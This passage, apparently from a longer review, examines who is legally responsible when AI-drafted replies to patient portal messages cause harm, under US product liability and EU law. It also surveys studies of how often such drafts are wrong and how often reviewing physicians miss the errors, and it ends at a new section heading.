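A product liability claim does not depend on the physician having been careless. In the United States, a plaintiff can generally argue that an individual item was badly made, that the design was unsafe, or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. For the amlodipine draft, the design claim would be that the software should have included scanned letters. The warning claim would be that, if the software could not include them, the maker should have disclosed this on the screen.

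She would first have to persuade the court that the software is a product. Courts have long been reluctant to apply product liability to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected such a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat. A developer would argue that a drafted reply is also just text. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over Character Technologies' chatbot go forward, to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. Her complaint about the missing letter fits that distinction well, because it concerns what the software retrieves.

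Proof is the next obstacle. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, says patients may struggle to get information about a product's inner workings, to propose a reasonable alternative design, and to show that the AI caused the bad outcome. This patient could easily propose an alternative design, such as one that warns that the software has not read the scanned documents. Causation would be harder to show, because the developer would argue that the physician made an independent decision to send the reply and could have opened the letter himself.

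Her claim against the model developer would be weaker than her claim against the record vendor. OpenAI's model never received the letter, and a model can't be expected to mention a drug that isn't in its input. One could still fault the draft for not asking a 74-year-old about falls, but many human-written replies omit that question too.

Cohen also warns that the parties may blame one another, a central argument for holding only the sender responsible. *Joint and several liability* partly addresses this problem. Where it applies, an injured patient can collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, who must then settle the shares among themselves. Many states have limited the rule, and patients there bear more of the risk of suing the wrong defendant or one that can't pay.

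### Contracts that send the risk back

A software contract can make the shares that the parties pay differ from those a jury sets. It may disclaim warranties, cap the vendor's liability at some multiple of the fees, or require the customer to indemnify the vendor, meaning to reimburse it for what it has to pay others.

Suppose a jury puts the patient's loss at $100,000 and assigns 40% of the fault to the physician, 30% to his health system and 30% to the record vendor. As the physician's employer, the health system pays his share and its own, $70,000 in total. If it has also agreed to indemnify the vendor, it pays the remaining $30,000. The patient is still fully compensated, but the vendor no longer has a financial reason to fix the design, which was the purpose of holding it liable for what it controls.

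Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's October framework targets vendor indemnification clauses. Large hospital systems may be able to negotiate these clauses away, but a small practice that rents its record software probably can't. Courts will often enforce such a clause between two businesses if it is clearly worded.

An Alabama case suggests that contract terms may also affect the patient's own claim. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, which reached the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023 (No. SC-2022-0847), a family brought a wrongful-death suit involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the software developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

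That one-sentence press summary leaves the legal reasoning unclear. A license between a developer and a clinic does not ordinarily take away the rights of a patient who never agreed to it, but it could be evidence of the developer's role. If the developer had agreed to supply software and had left diagnosis to physicians, a court might find that it never took on a duty of care toward the patient. Under that reasoning, a developer that did more than its license described could still be liable. If the license terms alone were enough, any developer could protect itself by adding a sentence to them. The press account does not show which reasoning the opinion supports, so it is poor evidence for a general rule that human review shields developers.

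The reasoning matters for drafting tools because their vendors rely on the same division of labor, as do OpenAI's terms of use. If courts treat such terms as decisive, the reviewer will carry the legal risk regardless of how the tool works in practice, which would be close to the arrangement Elish describes.

### What European law changes

The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules to account for software. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put Directive 2024/2853 into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Private parties generally cannot sue each other under a directive until a state has adopted it, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline might have to rely on the old rules until then.

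The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, which removes the first obstacle American patients face. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

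Two further provisions affect human review. A manufacturer's liability to the patient remains the same even if someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage, so the record vendor could not reduce what it owes her by blaming a careless physician. It could seek a contribution from him afterwards under national law. A manufacturer also cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, though an indemnity clause might still move the cost between businesses.

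Developers would have one argument left, which is that a drafted reply is information, and the directive's recitals say that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's top court held that a printed Austrian newspaper was not defective merely because a column in it gave wrong and harmful advice on using grated horseradish. A vendor might compare a drafted reply to that column. The comparison seems weak for software that selects a patient's records and generates advice from them, but no court is known to have settled the point.

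Most claims against European hospitals and clinicians will still fall under national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

The EU's AI Act deals with prevention by requiring developers of high-risk systems to design them for effective human oversight. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly, and to disregard or override the system's output. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act therefore makes developers and employers responsible for providing the conditions for reliable review, while American law focuses mostly on whether the reviewer was careful. But the Act's requirement on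 automation bias is modest, since people who are aware of the bias may still be subject to it.

These duties probably do not cover an ordinary message-drafting tool. A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to have a use the Act lists, and the health-related ones include deciding eligibility for public healthcare services, pricing health insurance and triaging emergency patients. Answering portal messages isn't listed, although a tool that also sorted messages by urgency could come close to triage. The second is to be a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. Under EU device rules, that generally includes software intended to provide information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A vendor that describes its tool as a writing aid will say it has no such purpose, but a regulator might disagree if the tool reads a medication list and advises a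 patient to keep taking a drug.

Even tools that qualify do not face the high-risk duties yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments to the Act have moved those duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Whether the FDA regulates drafting tools

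The FDA has not treated reply-drafting tools as medical devices. Bettelheim notes that the agency oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a device, and that hospitals use a great deal of AI that doesn't. Vendors have generally supplied drafting as a feature of the record system without seeking FDA authorization.

This practice is better established than its legal basis. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative software, which would cover a draft about parking. It also excludes some software that gives clinicians recommendations, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on the recommendation. A draft that tells a patient to stay on amlodipine looks like a treatment recommendation. If the screen doesn't list the chart entries behind the draft, it is doubtful that the clinician can review its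 basis.

The exclusion applies only to recommendations made to health professionals, so the vendor could not rely on it if the software sent the same advice straight to patients. Human review therefore lets the product reach patients without FDA review, but the reviewer may be the first person blamed when the product fails.

The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework, but a new one would cover drafting tools only if the agency counted them as devices. The lack of federal review of these tools has one advantage for injured patients, because federal approval of a high-risk device can block many state-law claims against its maker. The maker of an unreviewed drafting tool cannot use that defense.

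### Three versions of the dizzy patient's case

The fair division of responsibility depends on the facts, as three variants of the invented case show. In each, the woman follows the reply, faints some days later and breaks her hip. The divisions are judgments about fairness, with notes on where the law might differ.

A patient's message names amlodipine, but the AI draft below it refers to lisinopril, a different blood-pressure drug, and assures her that dizziness has nothing to do with that drug. The physician could catch the error by comparing the draft with her message. He is free to ignore drafts and has time scheduled for the inbox, but he sends this one without reading it.

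Nearly all of the responsibility is his, because he had the information he needed and could have fixed the mistake in seconds. His employer would still have to pay for his negligence, although its managers did nothing wrong. The developers should find out why the model confused two drugs, and under the new European rules the patient might recover damages from them as well. But their share of the blame is small, because review can reasonably be expected to catch this kind of error.

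**A required tool under a time quota.** Now suppose the health system requires clinicians to start from the draft and answer 30 messages an hour, or one every two minutes. The draft is the original one, which leaves out the falls and the diuretic. Checking recent letters would take two more minutes and put the physician one message behind.

Most of the responsibility moves to the health system, which bought a tool that depends on review and then did not leave physicians time for it. The result would be similar under the AMA's policy, because the health system required them to use the product. The physician should keep some responsibility, because dizziness in a 74-year-old on a new blood-pressure drug is a good reason to break a quota, and courts rarely accept a heavy workload as an excuse. If he had warned his managers in writing that the quota was unsafe, some of his share should shift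 to them. The record vendor shares the blame because its screen doesn't show that there is an unread letter.

**A draft built on an outdated medication list.** In the last variant, the tool is optional and the physician has enough time. But the model received a month-old medication list that is missing the diuretic from the woman's heart clinic, so the draft tells her that amlodipine is her only blood-pressure drug. The AMA has raised this kind of case, in which a plausible recommendation is based on incomplete or outdated data that the physician may be unable to verify.

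Who is at fault depends on why the list was old. If the chart was up to date but the software sent the model an older stored copy, whoever built or maintained the connection between the chart and the model is mainly at fault. That could be the record vendor or the health system's own technical staff. If the clinic's staff received the heart clinic's letter and never updated the chart, the clinic is at fault, and a physician writing without AI could have made the same mistake. If the heart clinic never sent the letter, possibly nobody who handled the reply was at fault. The model developer is least responsible in all three cases, because the model repeated what was on the list.

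The physician's share of the responsibility depends on what the screen showed him. If the draft appeared without a source, he had little reason to doubt a plain statement about her drugs, although a quick look at her current chart would have shown that the draft used an outdated medication list. If the screen had shown the list's date beside the draft, he would have been warned and would bear more of the responsibility.

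## How often AI drafts are wrong

Published estimates of the share of AI drafts that are wrong range from under 1% to 57%. The studies used different models and messages, but much of the gap comes from what each team counted as an error. The true rate matters for the dispute over responsibility because catching one serious error in 1,000 drafts is a very different task for a reviewer from catching one in every ten.

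### Four kinds of poor draft

AI drafts can contain false statements. In *Quality of Large Language Model Responses to Radiation Oncology Patient Care Questions*, researchers asked ChatGPT what patients feel during stereotactic radiosurgery, a precisely aimed radiation treatment, and it answered that they "will not feel any pain as it is non-invasive." But some patients have a frame attached to their head for the procedure, which can hurt.

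Other drafts, like the one about amlodipine, contain a harmful omission. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested adjusting her diet. A physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant.

A draft can also breach confidentiality. Suppose a mother writes about acne from her 16-year-old daughter's account, and the draft mentions the daughter's contraceptive pills. The draft matches the chart, so a reviewer can easily miss the breach unless they also consider who will read the reply.

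Finally, a draft can differ from what the clinician would have written. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* that clinicians disagree about whether to tell patients what to do if their symptoms get worse, since some think such plans burden patients more than they help. Those clinicians would delete the plan from a draft, but including it is not an error. Differences of taste therefore shouldn't count towards the draft error rate, and breaches of confidentiality are best reported separately.

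### Dangerous drafts in a simulated cancer clinic

The claim that about 7% of drafts could cause severe harm or death comes from a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024). In 2023, the researchers had GPT-4 write 100 scenarios in which a cancer patient asks about a symptom, and an oncologist edited them for realism. GPT-4 also drafted a reply to each. Six radiation oncologists first answered the messages themselves, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send.

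Each physician handled 26 messages, so 56 of the drafts received ratings from two physicians and the other 44 from one, for a total of 156 ratings. In 11 ratings (7.1%), the physician judged that sending the draft unedited would pose a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%), a risk of death.

The 7% is a share of ratings, though Hu and colleagues and TechTarget's *Gen AI patient portal messages OK, but need human review* both present it as a share of drafts. Between 6 and 12 of the 100 drafts were rated dangerous by at least one physician, depending on how the ratings overlapped. TechTarget also describes the 7.1% as the share with any safety risk, but reports that physicians judged the drafts safe in 82.1% of cases. Both figures can be correct only if about a tenth of the ratings fell between "safe" and "severe harm."

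Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was, and few got the medical facts wrong. This may explain why the study of general radiotherapy questions found only 2 potentially harmful answers out of 115, neither rated severe. Its questions came from the websites of professional societies, and answering a question about how to prepare for treatment doesn't require judging urgency. For the same reason, the 7% figure is probably too high for an ordinary inbox, where many messages concern refills and appointments. But GPT-4 wrote the Boston messages as well as the replies, and real patients may describe their symptoms less clearly.

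The study also found that the physicians' edited replies resembled the drafts. The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited replies 160. Two other physicians sorted the content of all the replies into ten categories. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the physicians' own replies, and fewer instructions to come in for an evaluation. The mix of content in the edited replies was close to that in the drafts (p = 0.81) and very different from that in the physicians' own replies (p < 0.0001).

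Agreement between physicians who answered the same message also rose once they had a draft, from 0.10 to 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues suggest that physicians may have adopted the model's assessment of the patient instead of using the draft to word their own. If so, the sender's judgment is less independent than the argument for holding the sender responsible assumes.

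Part of the effect could arise even if physicians check the drafts carefully. Two people who edit the same text will end up with similar versions, and a physician may keep useful advice that he would not have had time to type. Comparing the content of replies can't distinguish these cases from uncritical acceptance, but it does show that the draft influences which advice the patient gets, as well as how it is phrased.

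### Drafts of real patients' messages

*Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 201 drafts from a pilot at Ohio State University that ran from September 2023 to April 2024. Epic's tool, then based on GPT-3.5, wrote the drafts in reply to real primary care messages. Two physicians reviewed every draft, and at least one marked the information as wrong in 21, or about 10%.

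Other faults were more common. Fifty-eight drafts (29%) failed to address what the patient wanted to know, and 32 (16%) gave inaccurate information about the clinic's workflow. When one patient asked about donating a kidney, the draft explained blood donation. Nearly three-quarters of the drafts had at least one weakness, but that count includes clumsy pleasantries and redundant questions.

The 10% could be too low, because the reviewers saw the message and the draft in a spreadsheet without the patient's chart. They would have had no way to notice the missing diuretic in the amlodipine draft. It could also be too high for a typical inbox, because the team chose varied and complex messages. GPT-3.5 is also an old model now, and in this pilot it had no access to visit notes.

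The largest set of drafts from live use comes from Stanford Health Care, between October 2024 and January 2025. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that a physician checked 100 of these drafts using the available chart data and found at least one error in 57. This 57% is not an estimate for all drafts, because the team chose the sample so that an automated checker had flagged about half of it, while the checker flagged only about a fifth of the 1,570 drafts from which the sample came.

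A rough correction puts the error rate across the 1,570 drafts between about 31% and 57%. Even if all 50 flagged drafts in the sample contained errors, at least 7 of the 50 unflagged ones (14%) did too. The minimum therefore counts the flagged fifth of the 1,570 as wrong, plus 14% of the rest. The maximum assumes that flagged drafts were at least as likely to be wrong as unflagged ones. One physician's labels on 100 drafts can't narrow the range much further.

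Even 31% is three times the Ohio State figure, but the Stanford team used a much broader definition of error. Its list has 59 kinds of error, including replies that are too short or lack empathy, and the physician often objected that a draft did not follow the clinic's workflow. Telling a patient to call the wrong desk is far less serious than missing the signs of a stroke, but the counts are not graded by severity, so they can't be compared with the 7% from Boston. The paper's introduction says leading models make "clinically consequential errors" in a third to a half of outputs and cites the Boston study, but the Boston article reports no figure that high.

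Clinicians started from only 132 of the 1,570 drafts. The automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those, compared with 0.69 in the drafts that clinicians ignored. The checker's error codes matched the physician's exactly in only half of the 100 cases, but the difference is large enough to suggest that clinicians avoid many of the worst drafts, and that the drafts they use have fewer errors on average than the full set.

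Confidentiality errors appear to be rarer. Healio's *AI identified patient messages sent by proxies, but also broke confidentiality* (2024) describes a study by Gabriel Tse and colleagues, who had a language model draft replies to 300 messages from the portal accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. Two drafts (0.7%) disclosed confidential information to a caregiver unprompted. At that rate, a children's health system that receives 3,000 such messages a week would get about 20 such drafts.

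A breach of this kind can happen only if a caregiver is writing and the chart contains something the caregiver shouldn't see. Many of the 300 messages presumably did not meet both conditions, so the average also understates the risk for those that did. The name on the account doesn't reliably show who is writing. *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access* (Liang, Vedak and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that guardians directly use 64% to 76% of adolescents' accounts. In Tse's study, the model recognized 76% of the messages that caregivers had written.

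The newest comparison uses Epic drafts from early 2026, but it measures quality rather than errors. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's drafts for 51 messages to Mayo Clinic's radiation oncology department with drafts from two systems the clinic managed itself, based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six clinicians rated the drafts without knowing which system had written them. Epic's averaged 2.95 out of 5 for overall quality, against 4.27 for GPT-4.1 and 4.39 for Gemini. The clinicians thought about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with about 70% of the others.

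Access to the chart is a likely reason for the gap. In Mayo's own systems, one model searched the hospital record and the radiotherapy database, and a second model then wrote the reply. Epic's tool worked from a selection of patient data. Epic's drafts became less complete as messages got harder, while the other drafts barely changed in completeness. But the prompts also differed, so the study can't show how much of the gap was due to chart access.

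These ratings are weaker evidence about safety. The systems differed less in correctness than in completeness, and the clinicians agreed only weakly about which drafts were correct (kappa 0.25). Cao and colleagues also excluded messages that depended on attached documents or on earlier conversations the models could not access. Drafts replying to such messages are especially likely to leave out something important, as with the scanned letter from the heart clinic.

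### What the Dartmouth study measured

The Dartmouth study, presented in July 2026, drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural health system. The researchers used about 144,000 of them to train three small models, versions of Llama and Qwen that a hospital can run on its own computers. The test messages came from the remaining 2,000.

To protect patients' privacy, the researchers tested the three larger models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on only 100 partly synthetic messages. Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* incorrectly reports that they trained all six models on the conversations. None of the drafts answered a live message.

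The researchers scored each draft by comparing it with a clinician's reply to the same message. Software counted the sentences in the clinician's reply that the draft covered (matches), those the clinician would have to add (additions), and those in the draft that the clinician would have to delete (deletions). The score, which runs from 0 to 1, is twice the matches divided by the sum of twice the matches, the additions and the deletions.

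The score estimates how much editing a draft needs, but indicates little about how dangerous it is. If the draft about amlodipine makes five points in five sentences, a careful physician might keep three of them, delete the reassurance that dizziness often improves and the vague advice to book an appointment, and add a question about falls and a blood-pressure check for the next morning. With three matches, two additions and two deletions, the draft would score 6/10, or 0.6. That is more than twice the best average in the study, even though the draft could lead to a broken hip. A long but harmless draft could score below 0.1.

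Gemini 2.5 Pro got the best result, 0.26, with instructions that described eight themes of a good reply, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, and backup plans. The researchers also scored clinicians' replies against each other, as if one clinician had drafted for another, and got an average of 0.24. Much of the editing measured in the study therefore reflects ordinary differences between clinicians.

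The findings on diagnosis, treatment and questions are more informative. The table shows the share of replies that contained each kind of content. The model figures are averages for the three small models, so the press accounts overgeneralize when they apply them to all six.

| Content of the reply | Clinicians, all test sets | Clinicians, replies actually sent | Models without adaptation | Models trained on past replies | Models with added theme training |
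|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical assessment | 34% | 38% | 89% | 23% | 28% |
| Plan for tests or treatment | 19% | 27% | 82% | 26% | 31% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 2% | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Backup plan if things get worse | 22% | 3% | 18% | 2% | 25% |

The models offered assessments and plans far more often than any group of clinicians they were compared with. These assessments are not necessarily wrong, but a model that explains a symptom before asking about it will sometimes give the wrong explanation.

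Whether the models ask too few questions depends on which clinicians they are compared with. For two of the three test sets, paid clinicians filled in a form with a separate box for each theme, and for one of these sets the researchers asked them what they would write with unlimited time. These clinicians asked many questions. The clinicians whose replies went to real patients seem to have asked almost as few as the models did. Some of them may have phoned the patient or already known the answer, and others were probably in a hurry.

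This complicates the idea of improving drafts by training models on clinicians' past replies. After this training, the three small models wrote like busy clinicians. They no longer included too many assessments and plans, but they still asked almost no questions and nearly stopped offering backup plans.

To correct this, Seegmiller and colleagues added another training stage, called TADPOLE. A separate model wrote two versions of each sample reply, one with more content on a given theme and one with that content removed. The researchers then trained the drafting models to prefer the fuller version. The share of drafts that asked about symptoms rose from 2% to 29%, and the share that included backup plans rose from 2% to 25%. On the partly synthetic messages, the average score rose from 0.16 without adaptation to 0.20. When drafts were compared with the replies actually sent, it rose from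 0.10 to 0.14, slightly below the 0.15 achieved by training on past replies alone.

Dartmouth's news release describes the gains as a 33% improvement in accuracy and a 26% reduction in editing. The 33% is a relative increase in the matching score, and the 26% is the best score itself, which the release treats as the share of editing a draft would save. The researchers compared texts and did not time anyone, so the study can't support the release's statement that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply. The release lists editing time as a subject for future work, and quotes co-author Tim Burdick as saying that colleagues find drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

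### How often clinicians' own replies are wrong

A draft error rate of 10% would be alarming if clinicians writing alone made errors in 2% of their replies, but reassuring if they made errors in 20%. None of the studies described here reports the error rate for clinicians writing alone. Several had the same judges assess both clinicians' and models' replies, but they mostly report average ratings, which can hide a rare and serious mistake.

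The results in Hu and colleagues' review are mixed. Dermatology reviewers rated physicians' answers to 31 messages as more accurate than those of GPT-3.5. In a primary care comparison of only 10 messages, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored higher on accuracy than the clinicians' real replies. The study closest to an error count is by Tailor and colleagues, who had retina specialists check answers to 21 questions for incorrect, inappropriate or missing content. GPT-4 performed about as well as the human experts on these safety measures, but Hu and colleagues give no percentages for either.

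Indirect evidence also suggests that unaided replies are far from a perfect standard. When the Boston oncologists answered the same message without a draft, they agreed on what to include barely more than chance would predict. Two different replies can both be acceptable, but with agreement that low, some patients were probably not told something that another specialist would have considered important. The replies sent at Dartmouth also suggest that physicians often don't ask follow-up questions, an omission that can be as harmful in their own replies as in a draft.

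A health system could measure the error rate fairly easily. Stanford's archive already holds the patient's message, the AI draft and the clinician's final reply for more than 146,000 exchanges, and clinicians ignored most of the drafts. A physician could check the drafts and final replies against the same list of errors without knowing which was which, although seeing the drafts may have influenced even the replies that clinicians wrote from scratch.

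## Whether clinicians catch the errors

A high draft error rate would do little harm if reviewers corrected nearly every bad draft, but in a 2025 simulation, primary care physicians missed about two-thirds of the erroneous drafts they reviewed. The simulation was small and artificial, so we need to check whether other research supports expecting the same result in a real inbox.

### Why fluent drafts are hard to check

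An individual reviewer rarely sees a serious error. If 1 draft in 50 is dangerous, a physician who uses five drafts a week will come across one about every ten weeks. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) uses the term *automation complacency* for people's tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially reliable ones. It calls the resulting loss of attention over time a *vigilance decrement*.

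Each correct draft also gives the reviewer a reason to trust the next one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Long experience offered only partial protection, as the figures for very experienced radiologists were 82% and 46%. All the radiologists saw the 10 correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the trust those suggestions built.

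A draft also gives the reviewer an interpretation before they have formed their own. The physician who reads that dizziness is a known side effect of amlodipine is likely to ask whether that is true, which it is. Without the draft, he might have asked what else could make a 74-year-old dizzy. AHRQ describes two habits of mind that make this worse: *functional fixedness*, which is difficulty thinking beyond the most obvious solution, and *confirmation bias*, which is a preference for information that fits what one already believes.

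*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before making their own judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists first estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they revised an estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold only 67 times, and 38 of those changes replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one.

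That is about 7% of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it isn't a miss rate. But it suggests that experts who have already committed to a view don't give it up easily. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Clinicians who answer portal messages usually see the AI's draft before they have formed their own view.

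Omissions are especially hard to catch. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI did not prompt them to. A reviewer can check a wrong dose against the chart, but the physician reading the amlodipine draft would have to stop and think about what he would have written himself to notice that it lacks a question about falls.

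Catching errors takes effort, which people tend to avoid. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, users defer to an AI's output more often when it is harder to verify. Correcting clinical content may also be slow. Xi's *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (2026) summarizes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which physicians spent the most time per message on those about clinical interpretation. A hurried reviewer therefore has the most reason to skip the edits that matter most for safety.

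Polished wording may add to the problem because readers can mistake fluency for accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Some of the German trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said that fluent, plausible answers could cause bias, and three recalled a case in which a model's output could have strongly influenced them.

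People also defer to bad advice from other people. Gaube and colleagues gave participants human-written advice but labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate under either label, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). A physician might therefore miss the same omission in a draft typed by a medical assistant, although an assistant who was unsure could say so.

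### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the researchers recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area and showed them 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians edited the drafts and "sent" them to fictitious patients.

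Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child.

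Some of the physicians who missed an error had edited the draft. Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged, but at least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have changed something else and left the error in. A health system that treated every edited draft as checked would have counted these as successful reviews.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use, although 4 of the 18 drafts they had just reviewed contained planted errors. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, physicians could miss a larger share of errors in a real inbox, where serious errors are probably rarer.

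The share of errors missed could also be lower in live use. The physicians had never met the patients and did not have their full charts. In practice, a physician who had prescribed a drug might recognize its misspelled name. This lack of context is a weaker explanation for the misses in the two most dangerous drafts, since the signs of a blood clot and of ketoacidosis seem to have been in the patients' messages. The physicians also had to work from a draft every time, whereas clinicians in live use can ignore drafts they don't like.

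With so few participants, the estimates are imprecise. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is about 43% to 82%. That interval accounts only for chance in who took part. The miss rate also depends on which errors are tested, and four drafts are a small sample of what can go wrong in a reply.

The most serious limitation is that no group of physicians answered the same messages without drafts. Fifteen physicians failed to fix the reply about the child, but some of them might have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug on their own. The simulation shows that physicians often fail to catch errors in drafts, but it can't show how often the drafts led them to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

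### A trial of physicians trained to use AI

Physicians might catch more errors if they understood how language models fail. In a randomized trial published in NEJM AI, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

The abstract of the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. The other half received unaltered recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group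 consulted the recommendations.

Physicians who received recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. They also scored lower for the single most likely diagnosis, at 76.1% compared with 90.5%.

The two average reasoning scores differ by 11.6 points, but the researchers report an effect of 14 points. The larger number is an *adjusted* difference, from a statistical model that accounts for other differences in the data. With only 22 physicians in each group, random assignment can easily make one group stronger than the other. Suppose the physicians who received faulty advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others if everyone had received the same advice. If the errors then lowered their scores by 14 points, the gap between the averages would be only 11.6 points.

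Both figures are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If the errors didn't affect performance on the other three, the adjusted loss on the faulty cases was about 28 points. The size of the effect also depends on the scoring system. The plan registered in April 2025, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives at most two points for the top diagnosis. A record from the recruitment stage, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, gives up to 18, while most other items are worth one point or less. Under the second scheme, a physician who followed the AI to a wrong diagnosis would lose most of the points for that case.

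The trial compares good AI advice with faulty AI advice, so it doesn't show that the physicians would have done better without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that measured a baseline. Correct AI support greatly increased their chance of a right decision, while incorrect support reduced accuracy below the baseline. In a randomized trial of 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), misleading AI explanations made students less accurate than those who received no explanation, and correct explanations did not significantly help.

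Answering a portal message differs from diagnosing a written case. The physicians in the Lahore trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and knew their task was to find the diagnosis. A physician clearing an inbox may have only a minute or two and may not realize that a draft contains a diagnosis. The reply about amlodipine, for example, makes a diagnosis by attributing the dizziness to the drug, but it reads like ordinary reassurance. On the other hand, the physician may know the patient, and many messages require no diagnosis.

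Physicians in the trial followed bad advice even though they were free to ignore it and had learned that models make mistakes. This is the result that applies most clearly to messages. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so training could still have reduced the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, have since tested whether warnings help.

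One live trial gives some reason for optimism about human review. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with those by physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. They interpret this as evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's content.

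But those physicians saw patients in consultations, where they could ask questions and form their own impressions. A clinician editing a drafted reply starts with the model's text and can check it only against the patient's message and the chart. Similar notes also can't show whether the physicians caught the chatbot's errors, because a few copied mistakes would hardly change the overall pattern.

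### How many errors reach patients

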